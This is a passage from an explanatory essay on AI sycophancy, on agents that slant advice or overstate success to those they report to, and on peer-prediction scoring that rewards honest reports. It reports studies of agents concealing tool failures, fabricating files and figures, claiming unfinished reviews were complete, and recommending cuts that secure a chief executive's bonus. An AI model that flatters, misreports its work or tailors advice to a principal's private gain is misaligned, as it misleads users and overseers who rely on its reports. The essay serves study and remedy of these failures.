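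After the reversal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some updates early and treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help if people come to regret bad advice, but they may never find out it was bad.

### Whether users want to hear it

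A study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues (2026) suggests that users won't reliably punish a sycophantic model. On personal advice questions, AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did. The models also endorsed, on average, 47% of the deceptive, immoral or illegal acts that users described, such as forging a supervisor's signature, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

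The researchers then ran two types of experiment with more than 2,400 participants in total. In one, people read about a personal conflict, took the point of view of someone involved, and saw a response from either a sycophantic AI or a critical but polite one. The other was more interactive. According to Stanford's summary (2026), people who received agreeable advice became more convinced that they were right and less empathetic, yet they preferred the agreeable AI and trusted it more. A developer that trained on their ratings would reward the advice that had made their judgement worse.

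Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, point out that this kind of comparison doesn't show whether talking to an AI is worse than deciding alone, so their own experiment included a group with no AI. Each of the 1,510 participants faced ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and how much tax somebody owes. They first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot for a few minutes, or talked to one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

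The ordinary chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o, was clearly sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after using it than people who had decided alone. This effect was at least marginally significant in 10 of the 30 tasks, and only one task showed a marginally significant effect in the other direction. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the effect on decisions, and 82.3% expected people with opposite leanings to end up further apart.

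In an earlier abstract of the paper, Conlon and Schwardmann called this result depolarisation. It probably occurs because slanted advice still contains information. More than a third of the chatbot's considerations went against the user's leaning, and some of its facts were useful whichever way she leaned. On tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Users who expect some flattery can also discount it, much as a boss can partly correct for an analyst who slants his reports. This explanation fits the finding that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than others did.

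The more sycophantic chatbot had a weaker effect, so the sycophancy did matter. But even that version didn't push people further apart than they would have been without any AI.

This is good evidence that ordinary sycophancy doesn't usually cancel the value of advice, but it is weaker evidence about personal conflicts. Someone who has just argued with a sister may want agreement, unlike someone estimating a tax bill, who wants the right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks, but their moral tasks mostly involved small sums and strangers. And when a decision has no correct answer, moving opposing groups closer together doesn't necessarily improve their choices.

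The two experiments also seem to conflict on what users like. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were somewhat less willing to use it again. Both results can hold if people like moderate validation, and so prefer an agreeable AI to a critical one, but tire of an AI that overdoes it. If so, training on user ratings would make a critical model more agreeable, but wouldn't push it towards ever more flattery.

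### How sycophantic recent models are

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. The average model was about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. This is the broadest comparison of recent models, but it covers only their first replies to 60 messages.

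Sycophancy can rise and fall between generations of one company's models. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) tested three generations of Google's Gemini on prompts that invited flattery or agreement, and scored the answers from 1 (not sycophantic) to 5. The average rose from 1.90 for Gemini 2.0 to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5, then fell to 2.01 for Gemini 3.0. A short instruction to put truth before agreement reduced the average across all models from 2.21 to 1.16. A Gemini model did most of the scoring, and its scores correlated only weakly with those of human raters, so the changes between generations are more informative than the exact scores.

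Reducing one kind of sycophancy may not reduce others. OpenAI reported that it had designed GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic, but Ye and colleagues note that it remained substantially sycophantic on the personal advice questions in *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026). That paper tested GPT-5 and ten other models. On open-ended questions, the models offered emotional validation in 72% of their answers, against 22% for human respondents, and avoided direct guidance in 84%, against 21%. When the two sides of the same conflict were presented separately, 48% of the time the models told both people that they weren't in the wrong.

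Information about the user also affects a model's score. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models the same messages with and without a profile of the person who had supposedly written them. Placing the profile directly before the message increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points, more than twice the effect of the judges' instructions in their training experiment. An earlier conversation with a different person also increased it, while a long, unrelated analysis slightly reduced it. A test that gives a model only a question may therefore underestimate how much the model agrees with users it has information about.

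## Do AI agents slant their reports to those they answer to?

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions, such as opening files, running programs or sending emails, and then reports to the person who gave it the task. That person has rarely watched it work. The agent may also have information about her that she never mentioned, such as how her company pays her.

### A bonus just out of reach

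So and Imas tested whether a boss's private interests affect the advice an AI agent gives. Eight models advised the fictional company described earlier, a maker of cleaning chemicals whose chief executive earns his bonus only if operating income reaches a target. Two sentences in the instructions varied, telling the model that it reported to the chief executive, the board or an external audit firm, and that it worked independently of the other two. The request for advice named the same recipient. Every version also told the model to be objective and consider long-term value.

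The income forecast also varied. It was $40,000 above the target in half the trials, which made the bonus safe, and $30,000 below in the other half, where spending less could still secure the bonus. Each model then recommended how much to spend on research, on marketing or on a mixing machine. The machine was a placebo, because accounting rules spread its cost over later years, so buying it couldn't affect the bonus. So and Imas ran each combination 40 times per model and got 5,757 successful trials.

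Cutting research or marketing might be a sensible response to weak income no matter who reads the advice, so larger cuts under the chief executive don't by themselves show loyalty to him. To account for this, So and Imas use difference-in-differences, which compares two changes. They first measure how much the recommended cut, as a share of the budget, grows when the bonus is at risk.

| The model reports to | Growth in the recommended cut when the bonus is at risk |
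|---|---|
| Chief executive | 8.1 percentage points |
| Board | 3.5 points |
| External auditor | 4.3 points |

They then subtract the auditor's figure from the chief executive's:

effect of reporting to the chief executive = 8.1 − 4.3 = 3.8 points

On a research budget of $75,000, that comes to $2,850. For the mixing machine, the forecast had no detectable effect under any supervisor, which suggests that the models were reacting to the income target and not just to bad news.

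The main result, a gap of 3.8 points, is suggestive on its own but could still be luck. If the supervisor made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur in the predicted direction about 6.5% of the time (a one-sided p of 0.065) and in either direction about 13% of the time. Pooling the board with the auditor gives a gap of 4.2 points and a one-sided p of 0.027.

### Whose bonus it is

A follow-up gives stronger evidence. The model always reported to the chief executive, but the bonus went either to him or to another executive. Recommended cuts grew by 12.2 points when the chief executive's bonus was at risk and by 4.2 points when the other executive's was. All four models in this test favoured the chief executive (one-sided p = 0.008). The documents stated that the model reported to one executive and not the other, which may have hinted that the relationship mattered.

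In a third version, nobody got a bonus, but the company would miss the earnings forecast it had given shareholders. Cuts then grew by 13.6 points, so a model can chase a target even without a boss to please. The models increased their cuts about as much for their boss's bonus as for a public commitment to shareholders, and much less for a colleague's bonus.

In the main study, spending $45,000 on research instead of $75,000 would free exactly the missing $30,000. When the bonus was at risk, models recommended exactly $45,000 in 30 of 320 trials under the chief executive and in 13 of 320 under the auditor. They never recommended that amount when the bonus was safe.

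Another follow-up told the models how much future value a cut would destroy. The gap between chief executive and auditor rose to 7.8 points, almost all of it because models reporting to the auditor cut 6.9 points less when income fell short. Those reporting to the chief executive hardly changed. The 7.8-point gap excludes DeepSeek R1, which So and Imas left out after it had moved strongly in the opposite direction. With that model included, the gap is 4.2 points.

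When reporting to the chief executive, five of the eight models recommended significantly larger cuts if the bonus was at risk, by 9.5 to 18.8 points. OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku did not. So and Imas chose the eight after pilot tests, partly to include both responsive and unresponsive models, so the results can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. Most of the eight were also small models from 2025 or earlier, well behind those that companies use now. The experiments show that a reporting line can bias a model's advice, but not whether it biases the advice of current models.

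### What the chief executive gets to read

Some of the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, in text the recipient wouldn't see. In one trial, the model calculated in this text that ending the research programme would lift income above the target and secure the bonus, then wrote that the bonus "should not be the primary driver" of the decision. In its rationale to the chief executive, it recommended ending the programme because the lead chemist had left and margins were under pressure, and did not mention the bonus.

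The rationale may not be a deliberate cover story, though it looks like one. A short rationale leaves out most of what comes before it, and So and Imas don't claim that the model hid anything on purpose. In other trials, models openly told the chief executive that the cut would earn him his bonus, as if this were an ordinary business reason. A model trying to hide its flattery would be unlikely to write that.

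So and Imas also tried adding a sentence to the instructions. Without it, cuts under the chief executive grew by 9.7 points when the bonus was at risk, in the four models they could compare. Neither announcing a review by an external auditor nor asking the model to consider all stakeholders reduced this increase. Asking it to identify conflicts of interest lowered the increase to about 7.3 points, a change small enough to be due to chance. The only addition that clearly worked said that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence the recommendation, which lowered the increase to 1.9 points.

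That remedy works only if somebody knows about the conflict and wants to remove it. A board could add the sentence, but a chief executive who sets up his own AI adviser has little reason to.

### Reports that look better than the work

Slanted advice is hard to prove in a single case, because nobody can say exactly how much the chemical company should spend on research. It is much easier to check whether an AI agent opened a file. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models tasks that couldn't be completed as instructed and compared the models' reports with what had happened.

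Guo and colleagues define upward deception as a final report that looks more successful than the record of the agent's actions. In symbols, it occurs when

Φ(report, goal) > Φ(record, goal)

where Φ is 1 if the evidence indicates that the agent met the goal and 0 if it doesn't. The inequality holds only when the report indicates success and the record indicates failure. It makes no reference to intent, so an honest mistake can count as upward deception.

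The 200 tasks fell into five types. The table gives the share of cases in which models kept quiet about the problem.

| Problem | Lowest model | Highest model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file won't open | 27.5% | 97.5% | 62.5% |
| The file doesn't contain the answer | 55% | 90% | 76% |
| The file won't open, and the model uses a similar file instead | 2.5% | 90% | 54% |
| The model has no tool for downloading the file | 30% | 97.5% | 72% |
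| The file doesn't exist online | 0% | 82.5% | 61% |

In one case, an agent gave a specific drug dose even though the log showed that its search for one had found nothing. When asked to download a document that didn't exist, some models wrote one themselves in 45% of cases on average, saved it under the requested name and passed it off as the original. GPT-5 often wrote such files too, but it labelled them as synthetic, so Guo and colleagues counted it as honest. They think this is probably because OpenAI had worked specifically on reducing deception in GPT-5. But when GPT-5 had no download tool, it failed to report the problem 72.5% of the time.

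The instructions caused part of the problem. Many tasks required a strict answer format, such as a choice from a list, which left no obvious place to say that the file wouldn't open. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three models, the share of unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5.

Guo and colleagues also told the same models not to guess and to report any problem. Unreported failures fell from 64% to 25%, from 83% to 50% and from 78% to 30%. They describe the benefit of prompting as limited. The drops are large, but a principal can't rely on the reports if a quarter to a half of failures still go unreported after a plain request for honesty.

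### Newer models

Later tests on newer models found the same problem, even when no tools were broken. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing sets of files, such as a company's code before a release. Every set was small enough for the models to read in full. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched, even though a file counted as touched if the agent saw a single distinctive line from it.

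An incomplete review is acceptable if the agent admits it is incomplete, but 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading. About half of all incomplete reviews claimed to be complete, and roughly another quarter didn't mention the gap. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents that falsely claimed to have completed the review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file, so the false claims hid real failures.

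Other tests give very different figures for the same models. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) set everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or clearing out an inbox, and added complications such as an order from a supposed authority or a corrupted file. It classed 24.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs as deceptive, 15% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, 1.7% of GPT-6 Astra's and none of Claude Opus 5's. But Opus 5 did much worse in *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which compares neutral tasks with versions that make deception more tempting. On long tasks whose facts change along the way, its deception rate was 58% in the neutral version and 83% in the tempting one.

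The same model never deceives its principal in one test and does so most of the time in another. The tests define deception differently, since Smyth and colleagues include silence about a file the agent never opened. The tasks also differ. Reading every file in a folder is tedious and easy to skimp on, while an email is either sent or not. A single honesty score for a model would hide these differences.

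The problem also occurs outside laboratories. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) examined 435 reports that coding agents wrote for real software developers and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim about the work. Of 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after a user objected, 69% had overstated success. Sorting out such a problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and about 13 minutes of the agent's time.

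### Pleasing, habit or plain error

An AI agent may report success because it hasn't noticed that it failed. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) examined the final answers of four models after making their tools fail in nine ways. Agents stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 38% of runs when a tool returned only part of the data, compared with 15% when access was denied outright. One agent received half the rows it needed, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750.

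Such fabrication isn't flattery. An instruction never to make up values cut fabrication from 15% to 6% when the computer refused access, but it didn't help when the data were incomplete (38% before and 40% after), probably because the agents hadn't noticed the problem. Preventing the models from reasoning before they acted raised fabrication overall from 17% to 26%, which also suggests that much of the difficulty is noticing the fault.

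Error can't explain everything, though, because the agents in Guo and colleagues' study received messages saying that their tools had failed. The researchers suggest that training rewards answers that look helpful and complete more strongly than it rewards admitting a gap, so a model produces a finished-looking answer whatever has happened. Such a trained habit could come from the same preference for pleasing answers that reward models amplify, even if the agent doesn't tailor its report to the particular person it reports to.

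An experiment in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for both explanations. The main model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, never misreported a failure when the tool returned an error status, but it did so 45% of the time when the tool returned "ok" with a blacked-out value. When the model was required to state before each answer whether the retrieval had worked, misreporting across all types of failure fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. A model determined to please could still have written that everything had worked, so this one seems mainly to have needed a prompt to check and an accepted way to report failure.

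If an agent slants its reports to please its principal, the slant should depend on what the principal wants. In *DecepEval*, Xu and colleagues kept the facts of each task the same and added a threat, a reward, weak supervision or a conflicting goal. On tasks that required tools, the nine models deceived in 2–24% of neutral cases and 27–81% of altered ones. Rewards had the strongest effect on eight of the nine. Error alone can't explain the rise, because the tools reported their failures explicitly in both versions. But the models may have read the added text as an instruction to finish no matter what, which is closer to obedience than to flattery. Claude Opus 5 deceived less and refused more often under all four pressures at once than under a reward alone, perhaps because the situation looked suspicious.

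When agents' mistaken reports all claim success, that is weaker evidence of a motive to please than it seems. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other AI agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which had claimed completion. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. Honest mistakes would also lean towards success, because an agent that overlooks a failure thinks it has finished and says so, whereas one that wrongly believes it has failed will probably keep working.

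To help separate the explanations, an experiment could make the failure unmistakable. It could also have the agent report to someone who would welcome bad news, such as an inspector hired to find faults.

| Explanation | If the failure is unmistakable | If the reader welcomes bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Plain error | Far fewer false reports | No change |
| Trained habit | Little change | No change |
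| Pleasing | Little change | Far fewer false reports |

The work by So and Imas comes closest to the second test, because they changed the reader but kept the facts the same. They found a modest effect. The results so far suggest that much of the false reporting by AI agents comes from error and habit, and that a principal's wishes add to it when the agent knows them.

### Self-reported success as a metric

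A principal who counts successes from her agents' reports will miscount, whichever explanation is right. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared what customer-service agents told simulated customers with what the company's database recorded. On airline tasks, the agents succeeded in 1,404 of 1,797 conversations. In 45% of the failures, they still claimed to have done what the customer wanted, for example by confirming a refund that didn't exist.

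If these agents also claimed success every time they succeeded, their self-reported success rate would be 88%, against a true rate of 78%. About 89% of their claims would be true, but that share would be lower on harder tasks, where a principal most needs reliable reports. If the agents succeeded only 20% of the time and still claimed success in 45% of their failures, 36% of their claims would be true.

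Self-reports can also rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose one agent succeeds at 70% of its tasks and admits every failure, while another succeeds at 60% and reports three quarters of its failures as successes. By their own reports, the first scores 70% and the second 90%. A principal who uses that score to hire, pay or train agents will favour the worse one.

Advani found that two designs of AI agent for phone-app tasks recorded "success" every time they finished, whatever the outcome, so their reports contained no information about whether they had succeeded. LLM judges didn't solve the problem, because they tended to accept confident closing messages as true. On customer-service tasks, no judge scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

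Even a score that doesn't rely on the agent's word can reward a false report. Zhang and colleagues describe a task in which an agent had to forward a return label to a friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent said so, while another wrote its own text file, gave it the label's filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher on task completion.

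Agents rarely made false claims when someone else could check the result. In Advani's telecoms tasks, the simulated customer could see whether the problem was fixed, and agents falsely claimed success in only 3% of their failures, compared with 45% in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks. Telecoms was the only setting where the customer could check, so other differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap.

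Self-reports are still useful for learning about failures. An agent trying to look successful has no reason to invent a failure, so a principal can usually believe "I couldn't open the file" and check only claims of success. If agents could gain by reporting failure, for instance by avoiding hard tasks they declare impossible, she would have to check those reports too. To check claims of success, she can use software to compare the report with the log of what the agent did.

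## How can a score reward truth that nobody can check?

A log can show whether an agent opened a file, but not whether it judged the contents soundly. Similarly, a boss who asks an analyst whether a project is worth funding may never learn the right answer. In Prendergast's model, she compares his report with her own opinion, which gives him a reason to repeat that opinion. She could instead compare his report with one from a colleague who studied the project separately.

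Such methods, called peer prediction, score a report by how much it helps to predict other people's reports on the same question. Suppose the analyst and his colleague each say yes or no to funding every project in a long series. Half the projects deserve the money. Each person is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree on 68% of the projects, because both are right on 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2).

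### Why paying for agreement isn't enough

The boss could pay the analyst whenever the analyst agrees with his colleague. If the colleague is honest, the analyst agrees with him 68% of the time by being honest and 50% of the time by flipping a coin, so he earns more by being honest. But if they both say yes to every project, they always agree without looking at any of them.

Rewarding agreement also fails when one answer is much more common than the other. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, give an example that fits product reviews. In it, half of all products are good. A good product satisfies 85% of its customers, and a bad one satisfies 45%. A dissatisfied customer should conclude that the product is probably bad, but still expect 54% of other customers to be satisfied. If a website rewards her for matching the next review, she will do better by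 saying she was satisfied.

Miller and colleagues solve this by scoring the prediction that her review implies. The website calculates how likely the next customer is to be satisfied, given what she reported. The chance is 71% if she says she was satisfied and 54% if she says she wasn't. Her score is the natural logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to whatever the next customer reports. On average, this rule gives the best score to the probabilities that a person actually believes.

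| What the dissatisfied customer reports | Score if the next customer is satisfied | Score if the next customer is dissatisfied | Her average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied (the truth) | −0.62 | −0.78 | −0.69 |
| Satisfied | −0.34 | −1.24 | −0.75 |

She does better by telling the truth, even though most customers will disagree with her. She has to trust the website's arithmetic, but she doesn't need to do any herself. The website can add a constant to every score so that nobody loses points by taking part.

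The method works only if the website knows the figures of 50%, 85% and 45% and its customers believe them too. Even then, honesty is only a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to lie. If other customers lie, honesty may not be a customer's best choice.

Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the figures from past reviews. If customers have their own views about how common good products are, the website can ask them for those views before they try the product.

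They also discuss Prendergast's yes-man. If he has to predict his boss's report, no scoring rule can extract his evidence alone, because his hint of her opinion also helps him predict what she will report. They propose asking for his evidence and his hint separately, much as Ewerhart and Schmitz's integrity contracts do. Choosing the comparison report at random after everyone has answered also helps, because nobody knows whose opinion to guess.

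### Answers that are more common than people expected

The economist Drazen Prelec found a way to do without the website's prior knowledge. His Bayesian Truth Serum (2004) asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. It rewards accurate predictions, and it rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. In the version that Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, describe, the reward for an answer is

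score = ln (share of people who gave the answer / share that a randomly chosen person predicted)

Suppose a large crowd of analysts, each right 80% of the time, assesses a single project that doesn't deserve funding. About 80% of them say no. Those who say no expect 68% of the others to say no, while those who say yes expect 32%. The average prediction for "no" is therefore about 61%. Because "no" is more common than the crowd predicted, the score rewards the analysts who said it.

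An individual analyst doesn't know that the project is bad. But if his evidence is against it, he expects an average score of 0.13 for answering no and −0.43 for answering yes.

The method can protect minority opinions because people treat their own experience as evidence about others. In the product example, dissatisfied customers expect 46% of other customers to be dissatisfied, while satisfied customers expect only 29%. A dissatisfied customer therefore has reason to think other people underestimate how common her answer is.

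Everyone must still start from the same beliefs about how answers are distributed, although the scorer no longer has to know those beliefs. Prelec's proof also assumes an infinite number of people, but later versions need far fewer. Kong and Schoenebeck mention that an earlier mechanism of theirs works with seven.

### Comparing the same project with different projects

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes two ways to score answers without prior knowledge. The scorer can ask people for predictions, as Prelec does, or ask them many similar questions and learn from the answers how often people would agree by chance.

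The boss can do this by comparing the analyst's answer on each project with his colleague's answer on the same project, and then with the colleague's answer on a different project. Shuffling the projects in this way removes any agreement that comes from the projects themselves. Her score is

score = agreement on the same project − agreement on shuffled projects

Two honest analysts score 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. The table shows what happens if they do something else.

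| What the analysts do | Agreement on the same project | Agreement on shuffled projects | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| One replaces half his answers with coin flips | 59% | 50% | 0.09 |
| One changes half his noes to yeses | 59% | 50% | 0.09 |
| One always says yes | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both change four fifths of their noes to yeses | 83% | 82% | 0.007 |
| Both always say yes | 100% | 100% | 0 |

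Saying yes more often can raise agreement from 68% to 83%, but it raises agreement on shuffled projects even more, so the score falls almost to zero.

Kong and Schoenebeck credit this approach to Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013). It needs at least three yes/no questions, one for comparing answers to the same question and two for comparing answers to different ones. The boss should use many more to reduce the effect of luck. Even over 100 projects, luck would typically move the score of 0.18 up or down by about 0.05, so a lazy analyst would occasionally outscore a careful one.

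### Mutual information

The score of 0.18 is one way to measure the mutual information between two people's reports. The most common measure, Shannon mutual information, compares how often each pair of answers occurs with how often it would occur if the two people's answers were unrelated:

mutual information = Σ p(x, y) × log [p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))]

Here p(x, y) is the share of projects on which the analyst answers x and his colleague answers y, p(x) is the share on which the analyst answers x, p(y) is the share on which his colleague answers y, and Σ sums over all pairs of answers. With logarithms to base 2, the result for the two honest analysts is about 0.096 bits. For comparison, two people who always agreed on yes/no questions, and answered yes half the time, would share 1 bit.

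The total-variation form uses ordinary differences instead of logarithms:

total-variation information = ½ × Σ |p(x, y) − p(x) × p(y)|

The honest analysts both say yes on 34% of projects, both say no on 34%, and disagree in each of the two possible ways on 16%. If their answers were unrelated, each of these four shares would be 25%. Each share differs from 25% by 0.09, and the total-variation form is half the sum of these differences, or 0.18. For yes/no answers that tend to agree, this always equals the difference between same-project and shuffled agreement.

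The score also measures how well you could guess whether two answers concern the same project or different ones. The best rule is to guess "same" when the answers match and "different" when they don't, which is right for 68% of the real pairs and 50% of the shuffled ones. Adding these rates and subtracting 1 gives 0.18 again. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, use this test for written reports, with a language model as the guesser.

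They have a statistical reason to prefer the total-variation form. Long reports can share a great deal of Shannon information, but a limited sample can't establish this without further assumptions. Suppose an estimator uses only which pairs of reports recur, and must have a 95% chance of not overstating the shared information. By their theorem, it could rarely guarantee more than about 19 bits from 100 pairs, however much the reports shared. The corresponding limit for the total-variation form is almost exactly 1, the highest value that form can take.

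### Why reworking a report can't raise its score

A result called the data-processing inequality explains why the scores in the table fall. It states that reworking a report can't increase its information about another report, unless the person doing the reworking has new evidence:

information(reworked report; colleague's report) ≤ information(original report; colleague's report)

The guessing test shows why this holds for the total-variation form. Suppose the analyst edits his reports. Anyone with the originals could make the same edits before guessing, and would do just as well. So the edited reports can't make it easier to tell real pairs from shuffled ones than the originals do.

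Kong and Schoenebeck turn this into a payment rule. The boss pays the analyst according to the mutual information between his answers and those of a randomly chosen colleague. Anything the analyst says is a reworking of his own evidence, so he can't earn more on average than he would by reporting it honestly. This is true whatever his colleagues do, as long as their answers don't depend on his, so honesty is a dominant strategy, which is a stronger guarantee than a Nash equilibrium. A colleague who reworks their own evidence can't raise the analyst's pay either, and usually lowers it.

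The simple difference between same-project and shuffled agreement doesn't offer this guarantee. If the colleague swapped his yes and no answers, an honest analyst would agree with him on only 32% of projects and score −0.18, so the analyst would do better to swap his own answers too. The total-variation form would still give the honest analyst 0.18, because swapping the colleague's answers doesn't make them harder to predict.

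The same reasoning applies to flattery. Suppose the analyst begins every report by praising the boss's judgement and ends it with three paragraphs of boilerplate. His praise and padding are the same whichever project he is discussing, so they don't help anyone tell which reports belong together. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu et al., 2026) makes this point about metrics that also compare a text with an unrelated reference, which discounts wording that is common across texts.

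An analyst can't raise his score by being uniformly rosy. If he adds one star to every rating, he has only changed the labels, and his score stays the same. If the scale stops at five stars, nobody can tell his inflated fours from his original fives, and his score usually falls. Uniform exaggeration doesn't help either, because turning every "good" into "superb" and every "weak" into "hopeless" gives the boss no new information.

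The inequality protects information, which isn't the same as quality. Two reports that both mention a project's name and page count are easy to match, but those details don't help the boss decide whether to fund it. Robertson and Koyejo warn that a score that resists manipulation can still fail to reward good work when agents add shared but unhelpful content. Experiments are needed to test how well the theory holds when language models write and compare the reports.

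### When everyone gives the same answer

Honesty may earn the highest score without being the only stable behaviour. If the colleague says yes to every project, the analyst's score is zero whatever he does, so he has no reason to study the projects. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, because the answers contain no information and nobody can gain by changing first.

The problem is worse in Miller and colleagues' original method, where babbling can score higher than honesty. If every customer claims to be satisfied, each scores −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 when everyone is honest. They point out that the website can take each person's points from someone else, so that customers can't all gain by colluding. Everyone would then average zero whether they were honest or not, but colluding customers would still avoid the effort of forming an opinion. The website could also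 look for suspicious patterns and ask an outside expert to check some of the products.

Scoring by mutual information removes the extra pay for babbling, since agents who all babble earn nothing. But an agent still has no reason to start working while the others babble. Suppose the boss pays $10 per point of score on each project, and careful work takes effort that the analyst values at $0.90. If he works carefully, he earns an average of $1.80 when compared with an honest colleague and nothing when compared with a babbler. If he doesn't know which colleague the boss will choose, careful work is worth the effort only if more than half of them are honest.

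Kong and Schoenebeck prove that such a threshold exists in general when agents either work fully or not at all. The boss can lower it by raising the pay. At $20 per point, the analyst would work if he expected just over a quarter of his colleagues to be honest. She could also hire a few people she trusts to be honest, add them to the pool, and tell everyone she has done so.

### When everyone swaps their answers

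If the analysts colluded to reverse every answer, they would still agree on 68% of projects and 50% of shuffled ones, so their score would still be 0.18.

Kong and Schoenebeck show that a scorer with no prior knowledge can't design a truthful method that always scores honest answers strictly higher than relabelled ones. If a second group of analysts has evidence that is the mirror image of the first group's, and reports it honestly, its answers will look exactly like the first group's relabelled answers. A scorer who sees only the answers has to give the two groups the same score.

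They don't consider this a serious weakness. Swapping labels takes as much work as honesty, pays no better and requires coordination, so it is unnatural and risky. A small amount of outside knowledge also solves the problem. If the boss knows the right answer for a few projects, or knows that most projects deserve funding, she can tell which label means what. Written reports are harder to relabel because words already have meanings, so an agent who writes that a project will lose money is unlikely to mean that the boss should fund it.

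### Different beliefs and too few questions

Asking many questions also removes the need for people to share prior beliefs. The analyst can think most projects are good while his colleague thinks most are bad, because the scorer estimates the relevant frequencies from their answers. The questions must be similar enough that the analysts can't tell them apart without studying them. If they knew that projects from one department were usually good, they could say yes to those and no to the rest, and agree without reading anything.

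The scorer also needs enough answers. Suppose two people each answer ten questions with random numbers between 1 and 1,000, and no number comes up twice. A scorer who just counted pairs would find that each of the first person's numbers identifies one of the second person's. The total-variation estimate would be 0.9, although the true information is zero. People could exploit this error by giving needlessly varied answers.

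Kong and Schoenebeck avoid the problem by assuming an infinite number of questions. With a limited number, the scorer needs an unbiased estimate, one that is neither too high nor too low on average. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) explains that the guarantee of the data-processing inequality carries over to real samples because the estimate is unbiased. Kong's determinant mutual information has such an estimate. For yes/no answers, it starts from the share of projects on which both say yes times the share on which both say no, minus the product of the two shares on which they disagree. The honest analysts get 0.34 × 0.34 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.09. If one of them replaces half his answers with coin flips, the figure halves to 0.045, and if he always says yes, it is zero.

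*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) proves that such a guarantee requires at least two questions for each possible answer, and that two are enough. The boss therefore needs four yes/no questions, or ten questions with ratings from one to five stars. The analyst and his colleague must also have the same number of possible answers. If the analyst could choose from five grades and his colleague from only two, no finite number of questions would give the analyst both a guarantee and a positive average score.

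These results assume that an agent treats every question the same way. A real analyst might look at all his evidence and then adjust his answers, for example to avoid saying no five times in a row. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (2026) studies this wider range of strategies for the determinant method.

Sometimes a principal has only one question and people with different beliefs. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, analyse a method for this situation. An "expert", which can be a small language model, predicts one participant's answer before and after seeing another's. The second participant's score is the improvement in the expert's prediction:

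score = log (probability after seeing the answer) − log (probability before seeing it)

If everyone has the same prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher score on average. If their prior beliefs differ, Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when the pools of participants and experts are large and their beliefs come from the same population. A lie that would fool one expert is then unlikely to work on average.

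Their formula can give very large numbers. Suppose the question is yes/no, people's estimates of how common an answer is differ by at most a factor of about 2.7, and learning one person's answer changes the probability of another's by at most the same factor. By the formula, about 1,300 participants and 1,300 experts are then enough to be 95% sure that nobody could gain more than 0.1 points by lying. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the formula gives a sufficient number, not a minimum.

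### Paying enough to outweigh effort and flattery

Even when a score makes the honest answer the best one, the payments may be too small to make anyone look for evidence. Multiplying every payment by the same positive number doesn't change which answer is best, so Miller and colleagues recommend raising the payments until they cover the cost of gathering evidence.

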